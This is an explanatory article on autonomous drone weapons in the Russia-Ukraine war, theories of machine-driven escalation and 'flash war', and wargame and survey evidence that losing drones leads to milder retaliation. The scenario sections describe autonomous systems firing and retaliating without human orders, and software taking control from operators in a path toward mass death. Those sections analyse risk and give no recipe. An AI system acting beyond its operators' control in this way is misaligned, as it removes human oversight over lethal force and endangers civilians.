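# Retaliation between opposing autonomous drone forces: escalation, unintended engagement and military AI safety

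## What autonomous drone forces are and how far they exist

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Engineers have begun to build such systems into small drones, and Russia and Ukraine are trying them out in combat. If two opposing forces both fielded them in large numbers, each side's software would react to the other's machines, and a mistake or a skirmish could set off a series of strikes and counter-strikes that no person had ordered. Some expect such forces to escalate a conflict on their own, while others argue that a government that loses machines instead of soldiers has less reason to hit back hard. People also disagree about whether design, testing and command can contain the danger or whether only an agreement between states can do so.

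### Levels of control

Most drones in the war in Ukraine are remotely piloted, meaning a person controls the aircraft's flight and weapons from a distance. An automated weapon carries out a fixed instruction without a pilot, such as flying to a stored map position and exploding there. An autonomous weapon system picks its target after launch from what its sensors detect. The US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons defines them in much the same way, but the UN's disarmament office acknowledges that there is no generally accepted definition, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026).

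The line between automated and autonomous drones is blurred in practice. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, distinguishes drones that perform tasks learned in advance but still need an operator to identify the target from drones that identify and select targets themselves. But the software in the second kind also relies on categories that people trained into it beforehand, so two experts can disagree about what to call the same drone.

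The levels of autonomy can be compared using one mission, in which a commander sends a drone to destroy supply lorries on a road behind the front. In the simplest case, a pilot watches the camera picture, finds a lorry, judges that it is military and steers the drone into it. On many newer drones, the pilot only marks the lorry, and software then tracks it and flies the last stretch. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, describes in Salon a Ukrainian module that does this over the final 500 metres. The software may also search the road, draw a box around anything that resembles a lorry, and wait for a person's decision. All these versions have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack.

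With a human on the loop, the drone finds the lorry and begins its attack without asking, while a supervisor watches and can call it off. To do so, the supervisor needs a working radio link and enough time. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* gives a cruising speed of 60 kilometres an hour for one Russian model, at which it covers 500 metres in 30 seconds. A supervisor watching a dozen drones would have to spot the error and stop the attack within that time. With a human out of the loop, the operator enters a stretch of road and a type of target before launch and then has no further part, so nobody would notice if a farmer's lorry came along first.

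A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate through software rather than through a separate operator for each drone. Either a person or software may approve its attacks. One person could approve every target that a swarm proposes, although checking the targets becomes harder as the swarm grows.

### Retaliation and escalation

Retaliation is an attack in response to an attack. Between autonomous forces, it would mean that one side's software launches a strike because of what the other side's drones have just done, under rules that people wrote earlier. Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope beyond limits the parties had so far observed. Vertical escalation makes the fighting more intense, as when an army that had only shot down enemy drones starts to bomb the bases they fly from. Horizontal escalation spreads the fighting to new territory or draws in another country.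 Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or quickly, and a weapon that rewards speed tends to reduce it.

An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. It can lead to accidental escalation, in which an act that nobody intended crosses a limit. For example, the lorry-hunting drone might mistake a civilian bus for a military vehicle in a town that both armies had spared, and the other side might then begin to strike towns.

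Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act. For example, a commander might destroy a radar that guides enemy drones, expecting a routine response. But the enemy also relies on that radar for warning of missile attack, and mistakes its loss for the start of a much larger offensive. Better target recognition would make the bus incident less likely, but it would not help in the radar case, because the weapon hit the target the commander chose.

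### Why jamming favours autonomy

A remotely piloted drone sends pictures to its operator and receives commands by radio. A jammer drowns these signals in noise, so the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both. Jammers also block satellite navigation, so a drone that has lost contact with its pilot may also be unable to determine its position.

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how Russian engineers have responded to jamming step by step. It draws on Russian documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Some drones unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which is immune to jamming but adds weight and reduces payload and endurance. The Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, relies on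 software instead. Once the operator locks on to a target, an onboard computer tracks it by its contrast and movement in the image, without recognising what it is, and the drone completes its attack even if the link fails. The software is cheap, and every mass-produced version of the Molniya has basic functions of this kind. CSIS cites about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025.

Ukraine has done the same. McAuliffe reports that in November 2025 a Ukrainian operator selected a target, probably a Russian tank, and the drone struck it after losing contact with the operator.

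A drone that guides itself over the last stretch still needs a working link until a person picks the target. If jamming breaks the link before then, the attacker can abandon the mission or let software choose the target. Effective jamming by either army therefore gives the other a reason to remove the human decision, even if its commanders would prefer to keep it. Autonomy could also reduce the number of personnel needed, since one crew could launch many drones. A drone with no radio has no link for the enemy to jam, but its own side cannot call it back. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) concludes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that, legally, only what people entered before launch can count as human control once a drone has lost contact.

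### What Russia and Ukraine have used

The earliest claim that such drones killed anyone in this war comes from the Ukrainian side and became public in June 2026. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, which follows a New Scientist report, gives the account of Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone maker Aero Center. About two years earlier, he said, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in around ten minutes towards an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to a mode called "Terminator", searched the area and attacked whatever their recognition software picked out. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. People had chosen the area, the time and the rule that anything found there was a target, but by Kokhanovskyy's account the software chose which soldiers and which vehicle to hit.

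The evidence for this is thin. Piloted drones flew over the area afterwards and found a couple of dead soldiers and one destroyed lorry. There is no video of the attack, and Channel 24's *Автономный украинский дрон тайно уничтожал российских солдат* adds that nobody has published other proof of what the drones did. An inspection afterwards cannot show how a weapon selected the soldiers, and on an active front it may not even show which weapon killed them. The rest of the evidence comes from the man who supplied the technology. McAuliffe adds that, according to some reports, the drones were preprogrammed, which raises the question of whether they selected targets independently. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy himself described the episode as a test that Ukraine never followed with wider use. The evidence for an older possible case is weaker still. Glavcom recalls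 that a UN report of 2021 raised the possibility that a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter had attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed any deaths.

There is more physical evidence of Russia's V2U, because Ukrainian forces have recovered several. It is a fixed-wing drone with a wingspan of 1.2 metres. According to CSIS, it carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and usually has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukraine's military intelligence agency first noticed it at a public event in Kazan, Russia, in September 2024, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). By June 2025, Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine, and the agency said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets without an operator, according to Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals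 components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025).

In a V2U attack, people plan the mission and launch the drone. A camera then feeds a small Nvidia computer, which runs an object-detection program trained to pick out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity, and the software selects among them. Whether people can still intervene depends on when the drone was made. The drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for the mobile telephone network, and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, an operator can also fly the V2U using its camera feed. Those from October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communication. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. The caution is sensible because wreckage can show that nobody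 could steer the drone and that its computer could choose a target, but analysts have to infer what the computer chose on a particular flight from where the drone came down.

Calibre Defence also doubts how well drones can choose targets. Software can learn to find armoured vehicles and howitzers because they look distinctive on a battlefield. But both armies move many of their soldiers in civilian vehicles, which a drone could hardly distinguish from other traffic unless it detected uniformed soldiers getting in.

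CSIS also attributes some swarm behaviour to the V2U. Six or seven drones fly in formation and may recognise one another by markings on their wings, though CSIS says this is an inference. In one reported case in May 2025, seven drones left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a decision by the group. But the drones that Ukraine recovered in the two months after the incident still had modems, so the published evidence does not rule out that an operator saw the same vehicles and redirected the flight.

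The best-documented deaths occurred in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation of the attack by The New York Times. Ukrainian officials and forensic specialists believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to that particular station, and that software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks picked the exact point to attack during the approach. McAuliffe treats the case as a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's because a person chose the station.

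The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and it had a camera but no antenna for an operator. This is weak evidence on its own because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains, a drone on a stored route needs no antenna either. The investigators had stronger evidence from the drone's Nvidia computer, whose contents the Russians had not encrypted. Ukrainian specialists found terrain images for navigation in it, along with code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the system had learned to attack. All of this evidence comes from one party to the war. The newspaper's reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in their article. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS analyst, said that if the findings hold up, the deaths are the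 first documented case of their kind among civilians.

The drone seems to have missed. Rzeczpospolita reports that it hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded there. If so, the three people died because of a flight failure, not because software identified them as a target. The drone still killed people whom neither the operator nor, apparently, the program had selected.

Ukraine is also running trials. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used drones in occupied Crimea that choose targets without any radio connection to a pilot. He said the type was not in mass production. Meduza knows of no reported deaths from these attacks.

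These are exceptions, as most drones in the war are remotely piloted. McAuliffe finds no reliable count of drones with autonomous functions, but reports suggest that they are a small percentage of the millions that both sides have launched. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically do not carry out the whole sequence of finding, selecting and attacking a target by themselves. Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. Russian officials also speak of human control, but they mean being able to limit a system or switch it off, and they do not insist that someone check each target.

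### Drones that intercept drones

Interceptor drones attack other drones, mainly the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds in its own versions under the name Geran. To stop a Shahed, the defender has to detect it, launch an interceptor, fly the interceptor close to it, recognise it as the target, decide to attack and hit it while it is moving. Software can take over nearly all of these steps. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Kokhanovskyy is developing a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that would require a human only at the last step.

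The ministry's rule requires that last step. Channel 24 reports that Kokhanovskyy said he would very much like the system to work without it, and that he said officials are already discussing a looser rule with defence companies. An exception is easier to justify here than for attacks on the ground, because the target carries no crew and may be minutes from a city. However, the system could still misidentify an aircraft with people in it and bring it down.

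Some Gerans now carry a seeker that guides the final phase of flight after an operator has selected the target. If an automatic interceptor attacked one of these, software would be guiding both weapons. This would not be retaliation, because the Geran keeps flying towards its target and does not strike back.

### Autonomous forces against each other

McAuliffe's overview, the CSIS study of Russian systems and the press accounts of the Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia attacks report no case in which two autonomous forces retaliated against each other without human decisions. In those attacks, as in the reported V2U attacks, the software acted against soldiers, vehicles or a petrol station, and any response had to come from people. The closest thing to a machine response is a defensive manoeuvre that CSIS attributes to the V2U, in which the remaining drones in a group take evasive action and regroup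 after air defences shoot one down.

Such an exchange may have taken place without appearing in these sources. Drones without a radio link send nothing back, and a brief clash between two groups of them might leave only wreckage that nobody examines. McAuliffe writes that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones "has not yet arrived", though she thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years.

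For now, predictions about how two autonomous drone forces would behave toward each other must rely on indirect evidence. Incidents involving remotely piloted drones show how governments respond to the loss of a machine, but people decide those responses. Trading programs on financial markets react to one another faster than people can follow, but they are unarmed and follow common rules. Games and simulations can pit armed software against armed software, though only in worlds invented by their designers.

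## The argument that opposing autonomous forces would escalate on their own

Some arms control specialists expect that two autonomous forces close to each other could start fighting without an order from either government. They think the danger comes from how the two forces would interact, so it would remain even if each side's weapons had done well in trials. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) presents this argument in detail. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who assesses new military technology, and Frank Sauer, a scholar of international relations, both favour a ban on autonomous weapons.

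### The race for speed

Remote control slows a drone down because the picture has to reach the operator, the operator has to think, and the command has to travel back. Altmann and Sauer estimate up to a few seconds for the signals and a few minutes for thought. An autonomous drone can attack as soon as its sensors detect a target, so in a duel with a remotely piloted drone it would often shoot first. A country that keeps losing such duels has a strong reason to remove its operators from the decision. Once both countries have done so, a country that restored human approval would again have slower drones than its opponent.

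Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, described this pressure in March 2016. Altmann and Sauer quote him as saying that the United States would not let a machine decide to kill, and would delegate authority to machines only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer take him to mean that the race for speed will inexorably lead to delegation, but he was more guarded in the remarks they quote, and said that the Pentagon had not fully worked the problem out.

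Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled Work asking how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make worse but faster decisions. On this reasoning, an autonomous weapon could win despite making worse decisions than a person, so an army might field software it does not trust. Scharre finds the idea of a "speed limit on warfare" appealing but does not know how anyone could impose one in practice.

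In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre also argues that a massive swarm would present defenders with a threat that changes faster than people can respond to it. The defenders would respond by giving their own systems more autonomy, and people on both sides would end up trusting systems they could no longer supervise. Scharre still wants the United States to adopt military AI faster, provided people keep control of it. Those two aims will be hard to combine if the competition is as strong as he describes.

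Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that autonomous weapons could destroy their own side's forces before anyone could intervene, and that this risk gives commanders a reason to keep people involved in decisions. They still expect speed to matter most in future combat between uncrewed systems.

### Two swarms in a crisis

Altmann and Sauer then imagine a severe political crisis in which both countries believe war could break out. Each has moved swarms close to the other's, and neither has fired yet.

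If one swarm attacked, it could destroy much of the other before a person had understood the alarm. The programmers on each side therefore have to decide in advance how their software should respond to the first sign of an attack. The software then has a fraction of a second to evade or to fire back while it still has drones. Strategists call this a use-them-or-lose-them situation, because weapons that are not used immediately may be destroyed.

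One of the swarms then detects a false sign of attack. It could be a glint of sunlight that the software classifies as the flame of a rocket, a sudden move by the other swarm, or a malfunction. The first swarm fires. The second swarm's software correctly detects an attack and returns fire, as its programmers intended, so the first swarm is now under real attack too. Neither side's software is making a mistake after the opening shot, so better sensors could have prevented the exchange but could not end it.

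During the Cold War, officers who received false warnings of a nuclear attack had minutes or hours to check them, and they did not retaliate. Officers would not have that time if two opposing swarms were operating close together. Altmann and Sauer conclude that an exchange of attacks between the swarms could turn a crisis into a war or make an existing war more violent.

Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody can test or train for these interactions beforehand, and that it is technically impossible to foresee every outcome. The obvious obstacle is that no state would let a rival inspect the software that runs its weapons. Scharre likewise says that even a system that works well in testing will meet an enemy whose behaviour nobody knows. Software that learns and adapts in the field may also stop behaving as it did in trials.

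Altmann and Sauer support this argument with the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are unavoidable in some complex systems. They also cite runaway interactions between civilian programs, such as trading programs in the 2010 stock market flash crash and two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon. These cases show that interacting programs can produce results their owners did not want, but they don't show how often armed swarms would do so.

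The step from unpredictable behaviour to escalation also needs more support. Two swarms might both take evasive action and move apart, which would be just as hard to predict but would harm nobody. A surprise would lead to a battle only if at least one side's software would attack on doubtful evidence.

Altmann and Sauer concede that the mechanism works only when both sides have autonomous weapons. If a swarm fires by mistake at an army that people control, those people may still retaliate, but they can first ask what happened. The one-sided attacks reported from Ukraine therefore neither confirm nor refute the argument.

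However, one side may not remain the only one with autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that these weapons would spread easily, because they depend on software that people can copy or steal and on parts that civilian industry already makes. They wrote that any country able to develop armed remotely piloted drones could obtain a basic version. This prediction has held up fairly well. The V2U, for example, runs its target recognition on a small commercial computer.

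They also describe how swarms could lead to deliberate war. A swarm puts no crew at risk, costs little and can attack from many directions at once, which makes a surprise attack more tempting. They accept that none of these features is new and that leaders will not necessarily use a weapon more often because it is cheap. But they argue that the combination favors the side that attacks first, and so weakens crisis stability.

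This fits poorly with the story of the two swarms. If drones are cheap and easy to replace, their owner loses little by letting the other side fire first, and has less reason to program them to fire at a glint. The pressure to fire early is greater when the swarm protects something its owner cannot replace.

### Swarms near nuclear forces

James Johnson, a specialist in strategic studies, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that drone swarms could raise the risk of nuclear war even if they carried only conventional weapons. A nuclear-armed state deters attack by making sure that some of its weapons would survive a first strike, so it hides missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Johnson writes that swarms could search for these launchers, hunt submarines, help missiles reach their targets, or disable air defences and warning systems ahead of a larger attack.

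The attacker need not intend any of this as a nuclear threat. In a conventional campaign, a swarm might destroy air defences that also protect a weaker country's nuclear launchers. The country's leaders may then conclude that they are about to lose the arsenal and consider using it while they can. This escalation would be inadvertent, as in the earlier radar example.

In Johnson's account people make the final decision, whereas in Altmann and Sauer's scenario software returns fire. Johnson writes that for now it remains "axiomatic that human decisions escalate a situation", but he expects faster weapons to push leaders more quickly towards the most dangerous decisions. He also expects a state that doubts its arsenal would survive to become more willing to use autonomous systems in its nuclear forces.

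Specialists disagree about whether swarms could find submarines. The sceptics Johnson cites point out that sensors on small craft are unlikely to detect a deeply submerged submarine reliably, that batteries limit the craft's range, and that the ocean is vast. John Gower, a British rear admiral, thinks a fairly even spread of sensors might make a search workable. Drones could also wait at narrow passages that submarines use after leaving port.

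Johnson does not need to settle this, because he argues that the mere belief that submarines are vulnerable would be destabilising. China has a small fleet of nuclear-armed submarines, and its commanders might fear for them even if American underwater drones had instructions to threaten only other types. But Johnson says testing this would require a better understanding of Chinese thinking. His argument therefore depends on what leaders would believe, and he has less evidence for that than for what the machines could do.

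Scharre took a similar position in the 80,000 Hours interview. He considers a successful disarming strike very unlikely because the attacker would have to locate almost every mobile missile and submarine at the same time. A defender might still feel vulnerable, and Scharre thinks China's nuclear build-up is probably in part a reaction to American drones, satellites and other technology. If he is right, this fear has so far led to more weapons over a period of years, a slower danger than a hurried launch in a crisis.

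### Retaliation written in advance

Escalation could also occur without a false alarm or a misread signal. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) collects scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans. In one, governments replace soldiers with drones, partly because they expect fighting between machines to cause fewer human casualties. Millions of drones end up guarding disputed borders, and software takes over control from their operators.

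Leaders then write "red lines" into that software, which are acts the drones will answer with force. During negotiations they tighten these rules to look tough. The rules cover little at first, but the counter-attacks are, in Critch and Tsimerman's words, "overly zealous". One violation triggers a response that crosses a more serious red line on the other side, which triggers a larger response. Leaders who want to stop the escalation find it difficult in practice, and doing so would make them look weak at home.

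In a hypothetical case, country A instructs its drones to destroy any intruder and the unit that launched it, while country B instructs its drones to attack any base used to strike its territory. A strong wind blows one of B's surveillance drones across the border. A's drones shoot it down and then hit its launch crew inside B. B's drones respond by attacking the base in A that the strike came from. Each rule might look like reasonable deterrence to the government that wrote it, and both systems have identified their targets correctly.

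A government might accept a rule of automatic retaliation because it fears an attack so fast that nobody would be left to order a reply. The rule removes that worry but makes every false alarm more dangerous. If both governments have adopted such a rule, the glint of sunlight in Altmann and Sauer's scenario could set off the whole sequence of border rules.

The sequence continues only if each response is severe enough to trigger the next. If A's drones had orders to destroy only the intruder, the exchange would have ended with one lost aircraft. Critch and Tsimerman give a plausible political reason why leaders might choose harsher rules, but no evidence that any government has done so. They also give only one sentence to the step from border clashes to a war that kills almost everyone. They present the scenario as a possibility that people can still prevent, and it is more useful for showing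 how rules might interact than for predicting where they would lead.

### Flash war

Scharre uses the term "flash war" for fighting that starts or grows through the interaction of automated systems faster than people can intervene. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he warned that accidents could cause conflicts to escalate out of control. Stock exchanges have rules, called circuit breakers, that halt automated trading when prices move too quickly, but battlefields have no equivalent.

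In the 2025 interview, he pictured thousands of drones on each side of a front, all adjusting to what the enemy's drones do. Human commanders would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in individual exchanges. Neither side could pause the fighting.

Scharre also explains why instructions that work for soldiers may fail for machines. A commander can tell troops to defend themselves but not to start a war. The order is vague, but soldiers can usually work out what it means in their situation. Scharre is not sure AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, although he allows that they might. He thinks a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis would have been more likely to escalate if many autonomous weapons had been involved.

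Political leaders could then make things worse. If an autonomous aircraft or missile defence killed people during a crisis, the public might demand revenge, as Americans did after the warship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour in 1898. This part of the argument does not require superhuman speed, because the machines need to cause only one incident and people would then escalate the conflict themselves over the following days. Scharre admits that there are no real historical examples of accidental wars, though leaders have miscalculated many times. He claims that autonomous weapons would make miscalculation more likely.

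He also argues that the speed of a war is limited because missiles and aircraft still need time to cover long distances. An exchange of missiles might take several hours and a ground invasion at least several days, though cyberattacks can unfold in minutes. A clash between neighbouring swarms might be over before a supervisor reacted, but it would take longer to spread to distant bases. That would give leaders some time to stop it, if they knew what had happened and could still contact their forces.

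Scharre expects this to develop slowly. He told 80,000 Hours that the next five to ten years would probably bring isolated uses of autonomous weapons, that small swarms might follow in 15 to 20 years, and that combat too fast for humans to manage might take 30 or 40. The first part of this forecast may already be out of date, because Russia's later V2U drones apparently chose their own targets. But he did not expect armies to use such weapons in large numbers soon, and the war in Ukraine has not contradicted that. He also said that AI in general had advanced faster than he expected.

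### What is observed and what is assumed

Militaries hand decisions to machines when people are too slow. According to Scharre, warships have had defences since at least the 1980s that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, although crews have seldom used the automatic mode in combat. Human supervision of such systems can fail. In 2003 the US Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, and CNAS notes that people were in the loop both times but did not fully understand what the system was doing. No enemy was there to fire back after these unintended engagements, and the US military responded by effectively taking the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

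In Ukraine, jamming has done more than the race for speed to remove people from the decision, and nobody can recall a drone that has no radio, however slowly the fighting develops. Nor does every kind of drone need software that reacts within a fraction of a second. Two groups of V2Us flying towards each other at their cruising speed of 60 kilometres an hour would close a gap of 500 metres in 15 seconds. An alert supervisor with a working link would have no time to discuss the situation but could still order the drones to evade and stop firing. The software would have less than half a second only if the groups were within about 17 metres of each other, or if they fired bullets or missiles that covered the distance much faster.

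Rival forces already operate near each other. Scharre mentions close encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft during the Cold War, and between American and Chinese ones more recently. All of these ships and aircraft had crews. Small drones have limited battery life, so armies have a reason to station them close to their targets or carry them there. The argument also depends on the assumption that a government, knowing the risk, would place an armed autonomous swarm beside a rival's during a crisis.

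The V2U's target recognition, and the evasive manoeuvres that CSIS attributes to it, also give some support to the assumption that software would act on fixed or learned rules. Altmann and Sauer mention that some advanced defensive systems can automatically target the source of incoming fire, which is close to automated retaliation. But nobody has documented a swarm with orders to counter-attack another swarm before war has begun. Peacetime instructions could be much stricter than those for a front where almost everything that moves is a target.

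The claim that two enemies would have no shared authority above them is easier to accept. No institution can switch off two armies at once, as a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone. Each government could still program its own drones to stop firing after a certain number of losses, but the side that stops first has to trust the other side's software to stop as well.

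## The argument that losing drones instead of people makes retaliation milder

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent warships to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and an officer in the US Air Force Reserve, opens both his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), and his article *Wargame of Drones* (2022) with these incidents, and thinks Russia's reactions differed mainly because the first aircraft was uncrewed.

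If he is right, drones could make a crisis between two armed forces less dangerous, because each side could lose aircraft without feeling it had to retaliate forcefully.

### Remote-controlled restraint

Lin-Greenberg calls his theory "remote-controlled restraint". He accepts the common view that leaders send drones on missions for which they would not risk a crew, but he argues that this view covers only the start of a confrontation. Escalation then depends largely on how a government responds when a rival attacks its forces. He expects a milder response when the rival destroys a remotely piloted drone than when it destroys a crewed aircraft.

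He gives two kinds of reason for this. Governments retaliate partly to prevent further attacks, either by destroying the weapons the rival used or by showing that attacks will be punished. They also worry that doing nothing will make them look weak. These calculations depend on how much harm the attack did. A drone is a small loss, so a strong reply gains little and could provoke a larger attack.

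The other reason is that few people get angry over the loss of a machine, and anger makes people want to punish a rival and accept more risk in doing so. The absence of a crew seems to matter more than the drone's price. Lin-Greenberg notes that after Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard.

A government can also hide the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crew, because the rival has no prisoner to show on television and no family is waiting for news. When North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 Americans, the United States could not hide the loss, and it mobilised a large force.

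Lin-Greenberg cautions that repeated attacks on drones could still provoke a harsher response, especially if the losses made it difficult for a country to carry out military operations. He expects a country with few drones to reach that point sooner.

### The wargames

Real incidents are hard to compare because they differ in many ways besides whether a crew was aboard. For *Game of Drones* (2019), Lin-Greenberg therefore ran wargames in which he changed only the aircraft. He held the games at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard University in autumn 2017. The 28 players all had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or drone operations. He randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend to a senior commander how to respond.

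The scenario involved two invented countries. Dakastan, a US ally, was in a border dispute with Katunia. A Katunian missile shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a crewed plane, and that all four people aboard had died.

None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three teams that lost a crew did. Two wanted to hit Katunian military sites to weaken the country's air defences, and the third planned to attack any forces that obstructed the recovery of the bodies. Two of the three teams sent troops into Katunia for the remains, and the other requested them diplomatically.

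The drone teams did respond. One asked diplomats to condemn the attack and moved later flights away from the border. Another threatened sanctions, gave future drones a fighter escort and warned that it would use force next time. The third protested, raised the alert level of US forces and sent another reconnaissance flight. The fourth flew a show of force near the disputed area. One team would have recovered or destroyed the wreckage, but only if that was easy.

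The discussions partly support Lin-Greenberg's explanation. People who had lost a drone joked about it, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. Two of the three teams that had lost a crew talked about punishment, and an army colonel said "The gloves are off." But the drone teams worried more about appearing weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. They feared that Katunia would take advantage if they did nothing, and perhaps attack a crewed aircraft next. They chose warnings and patrols because these seemed less likely to start a war.

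Teams that had lost a crew also tried to limit the fighting. In one, a cyber officer wanted to move forces into position first and strike only if Katunia did not change its behaviour. An army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of missile launchers or a command centre. They settled on having a US aircraft attack a single launcher from Dakastani airspace.

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven teams are too few for the usual statistics, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes whatever the type of aircraft, the chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group is 1 in 35.

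How far the result applies to real crises is less clear. All the teams played American planners, and none included the elected leaders who would make the final decision. The teams responded to a script, so Katunia could not answer their moves or shoot down a second drone. Lin-Greenberg also warns that players may take more risks than they would in reality, because nobody suffers if they are wrong.

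### The surveys

Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers to test the result. They read a similar story and chose one of five responses, listed here from mildest to strongest: no action, diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose a milder response after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

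The dissertation gives a full breakdown for a sample of 78 officers and another of 1,609 members of the public. In these versions a rival shot down either a Global Hawk drone or a crewed U-2 reconnaissance plane in international airspace.

| What happened | Officers who chose a show of force or an airstrike | Officers who chose an airstrike | Members of the public who chose an airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|
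| The drone had no pilot aboard | 7 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 8% |
| US forces rescued the pilot | 10 of 19 | 6 of 19 | 16% |
| The rival captured the pilot | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 21% |
| The pilot died | 17 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 27% |

The figures for the public combine two versions of the story, one with a militarily strong rival and one with a weak rival. People were somewhat more willing to retaliate against the weak rival, but in both versions they were much less willing to order an airstrike over a drone.

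Twice as many members of the public chose an airstrike after a pilot was rescued as after a drone was lost, which suggests that they were not responding only to a death. Lin-Greenberg thinks this may be because attacking a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, and people treat the pilot's survival as luck. Among the 78 officers, the gap between a rescue and a lost drone was only two or three people, so the public sample is better evidence on this point.

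Four of the 19 officers still wanted an airstrike when the aircraft lost was a drone. One lieutenant colonel wrote that the type of aircraft "should be immaterial to the policy response", although he thought a death would be far more tragic. A government that followed these officers' advice would respond to the loss of a drone much as it would to the loss of a crew.

### New rungs on the ladder

Strategists often describe escalation as a ladder, with each rung a more serious step towards war. Lin-Greenberg claims in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". A government that wants to do more than protest but less than attack soldiers can now fly a drone over disputed territory, or shoot one down.

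*How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) describes how NATO countries responded to Russian incursions that year. They typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory. When three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace in September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. The incident ended with the expulsion of a Russian diplomat.

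Lin-Greenberg also offers a plausible but untestable counterfactual about the U-2 incident of 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. The incident led to the cancellation of a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, because the United States could have ignored the loss and the Soviet Union would have been embarrassed to admit the intrusion.

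The book gives two further reasons why drones might calm a crisis. They can collect intelligence that keeps leaders from misjudging a rival, and a drone attack is less of an affront to the target's honour. The publisher claims in its summary that the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are much less destabilising than people commonly argue. Lin-Greenberg is more careful and calls his predictions probabilistic. He accepts that drones do not prevent war and that leaders who see them as cheap may start more confrontations.

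By adding smaller steps to the escalation ladder, drones also make escalation easier. A leader who would never have ordered an airstrike as a first step might shoot down a drone, then attack the base it flew from, and only then have to decide whether to order an airstrike.

### Moral hazard

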